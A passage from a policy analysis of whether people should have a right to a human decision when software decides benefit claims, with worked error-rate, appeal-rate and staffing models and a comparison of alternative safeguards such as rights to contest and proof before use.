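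A machine's repeated error is also easier to repair, since one correction helps all 2,000 people, whereas the officials would go on refusing 600 a year. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges even where courts assigned cases at random, so an applicant with a strong case could lose because of who heard it. Human errors are not always independent either, because officials share training, targets and sometimes prejudices. A prejudice that most of them share will affect a claimant at one office after another, much as a software fault does.

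### When reviewing every case does harm

Whether a reviewer helps depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *h* the share of wrong results that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right results that the reviewer spoils. Review removes *h × e* of the errors and adds *f × (1 − e)* new ones. It therefore lowers the error rate only if

*h × e > f × (1 − e)*

Human review can add errors even when officials are ten times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one. The benefits office with 100,000 claims and an error rate of 8 per cent has 8,000 wrong results and 92,000 right ones. If officials reviewed every claim, corrected 60 per cent of the wrong results and spoiled 6 per cent of the right ones, they would fix 4,800 errors and introduce 5,520, raising the total from 8,000 to 8,720.

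| | Grants | Refusals | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 3,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Errors corrected (60%) | 1,800 | 3,000 | 4,800 |
| Right results spoiled (6%) | 4,020 | 1,500 | 5,520 |
| Errors after review | 5,220 | 3,500 | 8,720 |

Errors rise from 8,000 to 8,720. To avoid increasing the total, the officials could wrongly change no more than about 5.2 per cent of the correct results.

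Review increased errors only among the grants, where the machine was rarely wrong and officials took the benefit away from 4,020 people who were entitled to it. Among the refusals, review cut errors from 5,000 to 3,500. If the same officials had reviewed only the refusals, the office's total errors would have fallen to 6,500. This supports banning machine refusals rather than all machine decisions, and limiting review to appeals could make the gain per case even larger.

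As the machine improves, officials must spoil a smaller share of its correct results (*f*) for review to reduce error. If they correct 60 per cent of its errors, that share must be below 15 per cent when the machine is wrong one time in five, and below 1.2 per cent when it is wrong one time in fifty. Dell'Acqua's finding suggests that the share of errors they correct (*h*) may fall as well, because officials pay less attention to a system that is usually right. An official who overrules at random changes right and wrong results at the same rate, so *h* equals *f* and review helps only if the machine is wrong more than half the time.

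The formula also covers a ban, under which officials decide without seeing the machine's output. Here *h* is the share of cases the machine gets wrong that officials would get right, and *f* is the share of cases it gets right that they would get wrong. The error rate after the switch is the officials' own.

The inequality holds exactly when more than half of the results the reviewers change were wrong, so an office can find out whether its reviewers are helping without knowing all three numbers. In the example, they change 10,320 results, and 4,800 of the changes, or 47 per cent, are right. Among the refusals, two-thirds of the changes are right. To test this, the office can take a random sample of changed results and have a second team decide those claims without knowing what either the machine or the first reviewer concluded. A few hundred cases would be enough to detect the gain on refusals,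 but the office would need a thousand or more to be confident about a figure as close to half as 47 per cent.

This test treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing someone is three times as bad as wrongly paying someone, a reviewer who turns refusals into grants does more good than harm as long as more than a quarter of the changes are right. A reviewer who turns grants into refusals has to be right more than three-quarters of the time. A legislature should set these weights openly, because otherwise an office under pressure to save money will set them in private.

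### The decisions where a person helps

On this evidence, a human decision is most likely to reduce error when the machine is often wrong about that kind of case, the person can obtain relevant information that the machine lacks, and somebody can verify that information. The hospital case meets all three conditions, and officials would overturn few correct decisions there, since people who simply forgot the deadline don't have discharge letters.

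A human decision is likely to add errors when the machine is already accurate and the official has the same file, as when recalculating a housing benefit from income and rent. It is also likely to add errors when the official has extra information that is vivid but uninformative, like the unrelated violent crime that swayed the weaker bail judges. More training might help, but the best judges in Angelova's study had about as much experience as the weaker ones. An agency should probably choose its reviewers by checking whether their past changes were right, and give those who are usually wrong less power to turn a grant into a refusal.

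The objection that the right makes human error permanent applies most strongly to a statute that requires human judgment for a specified decision with no end date. A bail law based on the Wisconsin trial would still require human judgment if a better tool replaced the points system the following year. Legislators can avoid this by requiring the agency to test its reviewers against the current system every few years and publish the results, and by letting the requirement lapse for any type of decision that reviewers repeatedly make worse.

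That solution is available only if the right is meant to reduce error. Someone who bases the right on reciprocity would keep the human judge whatever the test results, even if that meant convicting some innocent people whom a machine would have cleared.

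## Estimating who would use the right and what it would cost

Under an opt-out or an appeal, officials see only the cases that claimants bring. The value of either right therefore depends on how many people use it and whether they are the people whose cases the machine gets wrong. Most people tell pollsters they want a human decision, but few appeal when their claim is refused.

### Do people find human decisions fairer?

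Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who loses a legal case. Depending on the version, he fails to get $2,500 back for a camera, a court refuses him bail, or he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. At the algorithm's hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 people.

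| Change in the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

The gap in perceived fairness is real but modest, at about half a point on a seven-point scale, and did not differ reliably between the camera case and the manslaughter sentence. Participants gave a hearing before the algorithm about as much credit as a hearing before a judge. In the second experiment, they rated an algorithm that held a hearing and reasoned clearly as no less fair than a human who did neither. A human who did both was still rated fairer, so the algorithm matches a human only where the human procedure is poor, as it may well be in a busy benefits office.

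Chen and colleagues also examined why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent, and the feeling that the person in the story had a chance to speak for only 2 per cent. These shares depend on a statistical assumption that nobody can check, and participants were judging a stranger's case, with none of their own money at stake. If the shares are roughly right, better machines could close most of the gap. But participants had less faith in the algorithm's accuracy even though the story described both decision-makers as highly accurate. Some people would therefore probably doubt a low error rate published by an agency.

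Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up with 7,651 participants, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, which added a third arrangement in which a human sees the algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. This closed the fairness gap between human and AI judges overall, even when the human barely looked at the case. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) likewise found that people viewed such mixed decisions much like human ones.

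Drafters can't use public satisfaction to test whether human involvement is meaningful, because an official who confirms 200 refusals in a morning would apparently satisfy most of the public. Chen and Hermstrüwer's team use the term "human-washing" for the danger that token oversight can make a bad system look legitimate.

Outside the courtroom, the results vary more. *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 58 studies, nearly all from Western democracies. An earlier version, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), gives more detail on 14 studies that compared humans with machines. In one, 54 per cent of respondents thought AI would decide more fairly and 33 per cent thought a human would. In several others, on hiring and criminal justice, people favoured humans, mainly because they believed that algorithms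 ignore context. The difficulty of the task seems to explain part of the disagreement, as people in one experiment rated humans fairer at complex decisions and algorithms fairer at simple ones. In another, on policing, Black respondents rated the automated decision as fairer when they felt that the human decision-makers lacked people like them.

The pattern is clearer in employment. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that people link algorithmic decisions with less fairness and less trust.

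People would probably accept software that recalculates a housing benefit more readily than software that decides whether a hospital stay excuses a late form. Much of this research predates language models, so the complaint that software misses context may now be less persuasive.

### Opinion surveys and Coglianese's prediction

Large majorities say they want the right when asked directly. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 US adults. About 73 per cent wanted a legal right to deal with a person in government, and 79 per cent wanted one when an AI "decides against you". Support held across party lines and among people who viewed AI most positively.

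The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 people in Britain in late 2024. Sixty-five per cent said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with the technology, and 61 per cent said the same of information about how a system reached its decision. The survey measured support for appeals, which would cost less to provide than a human decision in every case.

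Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects the preference for human decisions to weaken. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he largely endorses Huq's article and predicts that calls for a right to a human decision may fade, and that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions in at least some fields because the machines will be better. He points to eBay, whose automated system for settling disputes works so well that customers who have used it are more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute. He also notes that people wait years for some government decisions.

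Newer data do not show the shift yet. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Since late 2024, the share who had used a major AI tool had risen from 50 to 72 per cent, but confidence that AI acts in the public interest had stayed at about 46 per cent. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, and between 45 and 54 per cent would not use it at all for those decisions. The sample was not random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found that views leaned negative, even among younger adults, whom Huq expected to find machine decisions ordinary.

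By contrast, the share of Britons worried about AI that assesses eligibility for benefits rose from 44 per cent in 2022–23 to 59 per cent in the Ada Lovelace Institute's later survey.

Coglianese could answer that two years is too short a test, and that few people have yet had a government decision from a machine that clearly outperforms an official. Some evidence supports him. According to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*, over 60 per cent of participants in an online experiment chose an algorithm over a human to decide how to redistribute money, although they rated the human decisions more favourably. University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that people can view AI more favourably after thinking about human failings, whether or not the AI is fairer.

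Proof of accuracy may not be enough, however, for people to accept AI alone. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how they would want medical scans read if AI were proven more accurate than people. Only 3 per cent chose AI alone, while 81 per cent chose AI and a human together. Respondents did not have to accept a longer wait or a higher price for the human reading. The same is true of most surveys on the subject, so they measure approval of the right but are little help in estimating how many people would use it.

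### How many people appeal, and how many win

*Sue an algorithm?*, a news report on a survey by the research organisation RAND, hints that disapproval of algorithms does not make people more likely to take action. Respondents judged algorithms more harshly than humans for the same decision, but 24.6 per cent said they would sue over a job rejection by an AI, compared with 27.5 per cent for a rejection by a human. Answers about hypothetical lawsuits are weak evidence, and records of real appeals are better.

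American health insurers have to report how many claims they refuse and how many refusals patients appeal. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, covers plans that people buy for themselves on the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers refused about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 times, or about 0.3 per cent of refusals, and insurers upheld 66 per cent of the decisions they reconsidered. Patients took about 4 per cent of those upheld decisions to an independent reviewer.

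Appeals are more common when the treatment has not happened yet. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private plans within Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly serves older Americans. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of refusals to approve treatment in advance, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019. Insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals appealed. Marketplace insurers reversed 43 per cent of such refusals on appeal in 2025, according to *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (2026).

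People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so a success rate of 80.7 per cent does not show that four in five of all refusals were wrong. But some of the people who did not appeal very likely had good cases too. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. About 380,000 appeals succeeded, and some 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. If a tenth of the unchallenged refusals would have been overturned on appeal, nearly as many patients missed out as won.

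These figures are only a rough guide to public benefits, because they cover private insurers and do not separate refusals by software from refusals by staff. A patient disputing a bill after treatment may also be able to send in a corrected claim instead of appealing, while someone who has lost a disability benefit has much more reason to appeal. Drafters can still use the range of 0.3 to 11.5 per cent for planning.

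Many people don't appeal because they don't know they can. When KFF surveyed insured Americans in 2023, 40 per cent believed they had a right to take a refusal to a government agency or independent expert, 51 per cent were unsure and 9 per cent thought they did not. Among people with marketplace plans, only 34 per cent knew. Claimants also need to know that a machine made the decision, and only 18 per cent of Britons surveyed by the Ada Lovelace Institute had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits.

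The insurance data do not show whether richer or better-educated patients appeal more, which was Huq's worry. The Medicare Advantage appeal rate rose by half in five years, so take-up can change.

### What an appeal achieves when few people use it

Suppose that appeals come from 10 per cent of the 5,000 people whom the benefits office wrongly refuses and 4 per cent of the 25,000 whom it rightly refuses. The office then receives 500 appeals against wrong refusals and 1,000 against right ones. If reviewers correct 60 per cent of the wrong refusals and mistakenly overturn 6 per cent of the right ones, as in the earlier example, they correct 300 mistakes and make 60 new ones.

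The office ends the year with 240 fewer errors, but 4,700 wrong refusals still stand. In 200 of these cases, the person appealed and lost. In the other 4,500, the person never appealed. Perfect reviewers would have helped only another 200 people. Doubling the number of wrongly refused people who appeal would have helped another 300, even if reviewers were no more accurate.

The next table again assumes two undeserving appeals for every deserving one and changes only the share of refused claimants who appeal. The lowest and highest appeal rates come from the insurance figures.

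| Share of refused claimants who appeal | Appeals | Wrong refusals corrected | New wrong grants | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 90 | 18 | about 4 | 4,982 |
| 5% (the example) | 1,500 | 300 | 60 | 4,700 |
| 11.5% | 3,450 | 690 | 138 | 4,310 |

Even at the highest rate, 86 per cent of the wrong refusals survive.

Low take-up also hides many of the software's errors from the office. In the example, officials reverse 360 of 30,000 refusals, or 1.2 per cent. A manager could easily report that the software is right almost 99 per cent of the time when it refuses someone, though one refusal in six is wrong. Only a random check of unchallenged refusals would reveal the true error rate. The office has little incentive to do one, because every wrong refusal that goes unchallenged saves it money.

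The law can make the right easier to claim. The refusal letter could state that a machine made the decision and include a box to tick for a review, and the office could accept requests by phone without asking for reasons. These measures would not help someone too ill to open the letter, so a ban on machine refusals is safer where a person's only income is at stake.

Chatbots may raise take-up without any change in the law, because they can write a competent appeal letter in a minute. Suppose that 30 per cent of refused claimants appeal, whether the refusal was right or wrong. The office then gets 9,000 appeals, six times as many as before, but the reviewers' net gain rises only from 240 to 450. A smaller share of the extra appeals are deserving, because people with hopeless cases now appeal as well as those who were once too tired or discouraged. The number of wrongly refused claimants who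 get their money would rise from 300 to 900, which may justify the work, but an office that had budgeted for 1,500 appeals could not do it.

### Staff hours for each form

The cost of each form of the right depends mostly on how many cases reach an official and how long each case takes. The following assumptions are invented, and an agency should replace them with figures from its own records.

1. An official takes half an hour to decide a claim that the software would grant, and an hour for one that it would refuse.
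2. An appeal takes two hours, because the official has to read new evidence, perhaps phone the claimant, and write reasons.
3. A full-time official has 1,600 working hours a year.
4. People who opt out resemble claimants in general. The table shows the result if 4 per cent or 40 per cent of them do so.
5. Officials correct 60 per cent of the software's wrong results and spoil 6 per cent of its right ones under every form.
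6. Training, management, the cost of running two systems and any later tribunal cases are left out.

| Form | Cases for officials | Hours | Full-time officials | Machine's wrong refusals put right | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all machine decisions | 100,000 | 65,000 | 41 | 3,000 | 720 more |
| Ban on machine refusals only | 30,000 | 30,000 | 19 | 3,000 | 1,500 fewer |
| Opt-out, 4% use it | 4,000 | 2,600 | 1.6 | 120 | 29 more |
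| Opt-out, 40% use it | 40,000 | 26,000 | 16 | 1,200 | 288 more |
| Appeal, 1,500 users | 1,500 | 3,000 | 1.9 | 300 | 240 fewer |

At £30 an hour, the appeal costs £90,000 a year in staff time and the ban on machine refusals costs £900,000. Both use ten hours of work for every wrong refusal they correct, so the appeal is cheaper because it reaches a tenth as many wrongly refused people. Its advantage is that it creates fewer wrong grants, 60 compared with 1,500, since most rightly refused claimants never ask for a review.

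The result is sensitive to the second assumption. If an appeal took one hour, it would cost half as much per correction as the ban. If it took four hours, the ban would be better value for anyone who cares mainly about wrong refusals.

Both versions of the opt-out do badly because, at these error rates, officials do slightly more harm than good on a cross-section of claims. Surveys in which 73 per cent favour a right to a human decision don't show whether 4 or 40 per cent of claimants would opt out, and an office would need about fourteen more full-time officials at the higher rate.

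### Delay and a neglected human route

If an office hires too few people, claimants wait longer. Suppose it funds the 3,000 hours needed for 1,500 appeals a year, but 1,800 arrive. The queue grows by 300 a year, so after three years 900 people are waiting, which is more than seven months' work. The woman in the hospital case could then go seven months without her benefit, even if a reviewer could settle her appeal in minutes from her discharge letter.

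The office could go on paying people until it has reviewed their cases, at least when it is stopping an existing benefit. At £100 a week and an eight-week wait, paying all 1,500 appellants would cost £1.2 million, of which £800,000 would go to people whom the software had rightly refused. The office might recover some of that money later, though probably not much from people on low incomes. Doubling the number of reviewers would cost another £90,000, but if that halved the wait, it would save £400,000 in payments to people who did not qualify. Having to pay during the appeal would therefore give the office a strong reason to be quick, instead of letting it save money by being slow.

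Something similar can happen to an opt-out. If an office plans for 4 per cent of claimants to ask for a person and 40 per cent do, it will have 26,000 hours of work a year for staff who can do 2,600. The software would still answer within minutes, so claimants who need money soon would give up waiting for an official. The office could then report that the public prefers the software. An agency could therefore bring about the shift that Coglianese predicts by neglecting the human alternative, without the software's decisions getting any better.

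A statute should therefore set a time limit for the human decision and require the office to publish waiting times and results for both routes. It must also specify what happens when the office misses the deadline. If the claimant wins automatically, the office has a strong reason to decide on time, but in the example two in three appellants would receive money they do not qualify for. Continuing payments until the decision arrives is a milder sanction, and the office bears it whether or not the appeal has merit.

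Software can shorten the queue if the law allows it to grant appeals but not reject them. A language model could read each appeal on the day it arrives, restore the benefit where the evidence is clear, as when a discharge letter covers the date of the deadline, and pass every other case to an official to decide. If it settled 200 of the 1,500 appeals, the office would save 400 hours and those 200 people would not have to wait. The office would still need to check a sample of the appeals the model granted, since forged letters are now easy to make.

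## Comparing the right with its alternatives

Every form of the right to a human decision uses officials' time on individual cases. The main rival proposals would have agencies put that effort into improving the system instead. In the benefits office, 1,500 appeals a year correct 300 wrong refusals. If the misreading of four-weekly payslips causes 2,000 of the 5,000 wrong refusals, a programmer could fix it, perhaps in a week, and help nearly seven times as many people.

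That repair does not help the woman in the hospital case, because the software was right that her form was late. She needs somebody to consider a fact that the system never had. A proposal can therefore work well for the payslip claimants without helping her.

### A well-calibrated machine decision

Huq offers his alternative tentatively, in the last pages of his article. He uses "calibrated" to cover the quality of the training data, performance that meets the industry's norm, and respect for due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves open exactly what the last three require of an algorithm. His meaning is broader than the statistical one, in which a calibrated score matches observed frequencies, so that eight in ten of the claims scoring 0.8 for ineligibility are in fact ineligible.

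A statute might read: "An agency may make automated decisions only with a system that it has tested on sound data, that performs at least as well as comparable systems, and that meets published standards on procedure, privacy and equality. Anyone subject to such a decision may ask a court to enforce this section."

The industry standard is the weak part, because an office that gets one refusal in six wrong would meet it if every supplier's software had the same error rate. A drafter would do better to set a maximum error rate for refusals. The condition about training data suits a scoring system built from the agency's own files, but an office that uses a language model cannot inspect most of the text the developer trained it on, and would have to test the model on the office's own claims.

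Huq calls the right "justiciable", meaning that courts can enforce it, but he does not expect refused claimants to sue one at a time. His companion article, *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, argues that the problems arise from design choices that affect everyone, so separate lawsuits are a poor fit. It recommends combining advance regulation with aggregate litigation, in which many people sue together. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) adds that some injuries show up only in group statistics, which is a reason to sue as a group. Together, 2,000 similar refusal letters to payslip claimants are good evidence of a fault, even though each looks like an ordinary mistake on its own.

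The woman gets much less protection, because the software could meet every published accuracy standard and still stop her payments without asking why the form was late. She would have a claim only if "due process" in the statute included a duty to ask.

### A better decision, by a person or a machine

In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese interprets Huq as proposing a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. That right would be broader than a right to a good machine decision, because an agency would have to compare its software with its officials and use whichever decided better.

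*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) describes how an agency could justify using an algorithm under American law. The agency would disclose what kind of algorithm it uses and for what goal, and show that the results meet that goal at least as well as the current process does. Coglianese compares this to a regulator who penalises a food company for storing food too warm, and who has to show that the thermometer is accurate but not explain how it works. The comparison holds for claims with a checkable answer, as a thermometer can be checked in iced water. It doesn't hold for software that judges "good cause", which an office can test only against the opinions of experienced people.

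In the benefits office, a refused claimant who invoked the right to a better decision would get a human reviewer, because having officials review the refusals cut total errors from 8,000 to 6,500. She would lose that human review if a new version of the software got only one refusal in fifty wrong, because the same reviewers would then add more errors than they removed. Coglianese and Hefter suggest in *From Negative to Positive Algorithm Rights* that better tools might eventually justify a positive right to their use by government. An official who insisted on deciding by hand would then be violating the claimant's right.

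Coglianese worries that an automated state would lack empathy, and wants agencies to keep giving people the chance to talk to a human, express their views and have their difficulties acknowledged. None of this requires the human to have any power over the decision. The woman could describe her illness to a sympathetic official who cannot accept a late form. She would be better off if that official could at least order a new decision with the discharge letter in the file.

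### A right to contest

American proposals for regulating AI have mostly dealt with whole systems. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right as well. That right resembles the appeal to a person, but it is defined more by the claimant's challenge than by who answers it.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains two design choices that can be used to sort rights to contest a decision. The first is how much the law settles in advance. A contestation rule fixes details such as notice, deadlines and the form of a complaint, while a contestation standard gives people only a right to contest and leaves the rest to whoever applies it. The second is whether the law provides grounds on which a challenge can succeed, as well as a procedure. Together, these choices produce four types of right.

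| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "A claimant may contest an automated decision." | "A claimant may contest an automated decision that is inaccurate or unfair." |
| Rule | "A claimant may contest by phone or in writing within 60 days, and the office must reply within 14." | The same deadlines, and "the office must restore the benefit if the claimant had good cause for a late form." |

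The GDPR's right to "contest the decision" is close to the bare standard, since Article 22 does not say how or on what grounds a person can do so. The rule with grounds, which specifies both, is by far the strongest version for a benefits claimant. One existing scheme that Kaminski and Urban study, the US Fair Credit Billing Act, lets a customer withhold a disputed charge while the card company investigates. The equivalent for benefits would be to keep paying the claimant until the office has answered the challenge.

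A drafter also has to specify what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable and what kind of review follows. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* takes this list from work by Lyons and colleagues. Someone in hospital may need the right to let a daughter or a welfare adviser act for her, and the payslip claimants want it to cover the way the software counts income as well as their own refusals.

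Like an appeal, the right to contest does little for people who never use it, though it can help them indirectly. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that the US Constitution often requires government decisions to be open to challenge, and that challenges can reveal systemic errors. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds that this can save money in the long run. But an office could pay the one payslip claimant who contests and leave the other 1,999 refused. To prevent this, a clause could require the office to search its records for similar cases and reopen them whenever it reverses a decision for a reason likely to apply to others.

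### Proof before use

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Because evidence shows that people are bad at catching an algorithm's mistakes, he wants legislators to stop relying on the official at the end of the process and instead require the agency to justify the system before adopting it.

The agency would first write a report on whether an algorithm belongs in the decision. Some uses, such as Green's example of police facial recognition, would be prohibited however accurate they were. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness requires rigorous tests on the specific task and openness about the code and data, with a higher standard where mistakes do more damage.

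- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can decide mostly or entirely alone.
- If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.
- In the two mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may bring in the algorithm only as far as research shows that it helps.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants officials to work with software must test the two together. He suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners, and monitoring of overrides after launch. The agency would have to assume that oversight does not work until the evidence shows otherwise. It would then publish a report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. His model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval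 before they use surveillance technology. An EU agency's fundamental rights assessment, by contrast, does not need anyone's approval.

Green's plan would have protected the woman without her having to do anything. Recording a form as late needs no discretion, but deciding whether she had good cause does, so the office could not have let the software close her claim. The tests would probably have caught the payslip fault too, provided that the sample included people paid every four weeks. The plan also assigns blame sensibly, because managers who adopt a bad system without evidence could not shift responsibility to the caseworkers who failed to correct it.

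The approval process has weaknesses that he does not fully answer. Benefits claimants are a minority, and often an unpopular one, so an elected council may approve a harsh system because it saves money. Laboratory tests do not reproduce the workload and pressures of a real office. Suppliers also update their software often, and a statute would have to specify which updates require new proof. The process gives no remedy to a claimant who suffers a mistake it failed to prevent, though she could cite the report if the office had promised a lower error rate than it delivers.

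### Keeping machines out where they are unfit

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, but he would still keep machines out of decisions where technical limits make them unsuitable, such as when there is too little past data or the data may mislead. He also includes cases where there is nothing measurable to predict, an objection that critics have raised against scores for a person's propensity to violence and for a teacher's contribution to pupils' learning. Another limit is that some decisions have a moral component, and in 2020 Huq doubted that machines could handle this in the foreseeable future.

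For the same reason, he is sceptical of a proposal by the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett to have software turn laws into precise directives for each situation. The proposal assumes that a law pursues a single goal, such as efficiency, which public law seldom does. A rule on late forms, for example, has to keep the office's records current, save staff time and avoid cutting off sick people, and somebody has to decide how much each of these counts.

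Language models ease one of these limits, the need for data, but not the problem of measurement. An office no longer needs an archive of labelled claims to get a proposed decision, though it still needs claims with known answers to test whether the proposals are any good. A model can write a fluent assessment of a teacher, but nobody can show that the assessment is correct if nobody can say what a correct one would be.

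Whether AI models can make moral judgments is contested. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) studies whether they track people's judgments of what is "reasonable", a standard whose ingredients and their weights are largely unknowable. It cites initial evidence from Arbel that chatbots reflect some of the concepts people use in legal decisions. An office could run a similar test on "good cause" by giving 500 late-form cases to a model and three tribunal members, all working separately, and checking whether the model disagrees with the members more often than they disagree with one another.

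If a model matches tribunal members' decisions in 500 old cases, the claim that machines are technically unable to judge good cause becomes hard to defend. But the model could match the members by sharing their prejudices, and old cases are little evidence of how it would judge a kind of excuse that nobody has offered before. One could also still hold that a value choice about a citizen belongs to someone with public authority, but that is a claim about legitimacy, not technical limits.

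Missing information about the individual is a firmer limit. A model can use a discharge letter only if someone has sent it. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) handles the problem case by case in a system for allocating donor kidneys. An auditing agent checks each recommendation against the medical literature and can provisionally keep it, propose the opposite, or request further review because the evidence is insufficient. The benefits office could adopt this last option with a rule that software may not close a claim for lateness while the file contains no reason for the delay. The law would have to state the rule, since a system that doesn't detect the missing information will not defer on its own.

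*AI's growing due process problem* proposes a much broader limit on AI. It argues that AI "in its current form" cannot guarantee people the reasons and the fair chance to contest that due process requires, so agencies should not use it for decisions where due process applies. Like Huq's limit, this one could lapse as the technology changes, without anyone amending the statute. A law would last longer if it stated the condition to meet, for example that the agency can show which evidence led to the outcome, without referring to the technology.

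### A right reserved for a few grave decisions

Another option is to limit the right to a handful of decisions, as a narrow version of the ban that *The right to human decision* describes. This would spare the state the cost of human review in routine cases and answer much of Huq's objection, which is to a *general* right.

Lists of decisions that require human involvement are hard to keep short. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) says that automated systems alone should not control credit approval, health care, employment, criminal justice or access to essential services. Each entry is reasonable, but together they cover most of the decisions people worry about, including everything a benefits office does.

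A shorter list, based on consequences, might cover the loss of a person's liberty, home, child, right to stay in the country or only income. Suppose that 6,000 of the office's 30,000 refusals would take away someone's only income. At an hour each, those refusals would need about four full-time officials, compared with 19 for a ban on all machine refusals. If one in six is wrong and officials correct 60 per cent of the mistakes, they would put 600 right, twice as many as the 1,500 appeals did. They would also wrongly grant 300 claims. A list like this will still miss some serious harm, such as when a small deduction leads to the eviction of a claimant already behind with the rent.

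*AllotNet* (2026) describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid that may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". An agency can apply this rule without having to agree on a list of grave refusals. The paper validates the model on a synthetic population, so the tests do not show how well real reviewers would cope with a long queue.

Someone also has to choose which decisions go on the list. An agency has a financial interest in keeping it short, as Canada's self-scored levels illustrate. A legislature is the obvious alternative, though it may overlook people with few votes. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* would give affected groups rights, including the right to contest AI systems as a group. On that model, an organisation of disabled claimants could petition to add a decision to the list, and the legislature could require a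 reasoned answer by a fixed date.

### What one claimant can invoke

Defenders of the right object that collective safeguards give individuals nothing they can use themselves. Frank Pasquale takes this position in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), arguing that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if they would be better off according to some utilitarian projection.

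Suppose a supplier offers software that cuts wrong refusals from 5,000 to 3,000, on condition that the office abolishes appeals. Eligible claimants are better off on average. But each of the 3,000 people still wrongly refused loses money she is owed and cannot appeal, and the gains to others do not make up for that. Pasquale's objection is convincing against this bargain but less convincing against the software itself, since the office could install it and keep appeals.

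Job applicants may value an independent bias audit less than human involvement, an appeal or an opt-out, partly because an audit does not re-examine anyone's case. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* began with this hypothesis as a prediction to test, not as a finding.

Defenders also reply that a quality standard is worth little unless somebody can prove a breach. Verfassungsblog notes that court remedies generally address a decision's effect on particular people, not on groups or society. Evidence is an even bigger obstacle. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes claims with merit that end in dismissal or settlement because the decisive facts are inside proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases. A right to a well-calibrated decision would need a regulator with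 access to the system, or a rule that the agency must prove its software meets the standard. The right could also let claimants run altered versions of their own file through the software before they go to court.

Individual claims often reveal faults that affect many people. Bellovin's *Contestability* discusses *Barry v. Lyon*, in which Michigan refused people welfare because of wrong database matches. The claimants sued and won on due-process grounds, which was possible because American law already gave each of them a right to fair procedure.

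The defenders' reply shows that a claimant needs a right she can invoke on the facts of her own case, before an independent reviewer that can change the result, but not that the reviewer must be human. A right to contest with proper grounds would meet this need even if the reviewer were a second machine, built and run separately. The case for a human reviewer needs a further reason, such as reciprocity or responsibility.

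### Which proposals can share an office

| Proposal | What a wronged claimant gets | Who must act | What it misses | Can it include a human decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated machine decision | A claim against a faulty system, usually as part of a group | Regulators and claimants who sue together | People whom a good system gets wrong | Yes, as an appeal; a ban would exclude the machine |
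| Better decision | Whichever process makes fewer errors on average | The agency | People whom the better process gets wrong | Only while people improve the results |
| Right to contest | An answer to her challenge, and a new result if she proves her grounds | The claimant | People who do not contest | Yes; an appeal to a person is one version |
| Proof before use | No direct remedy | Agency leaders and whoever approves the system | Mistakes that survive approval | Yes, if trials show that officials help |
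| Technical limits | A person from the start, where machines are unfit | Whoever draws the boundary | Mistakes where machines are allowed | Yes, in the excluded fields |
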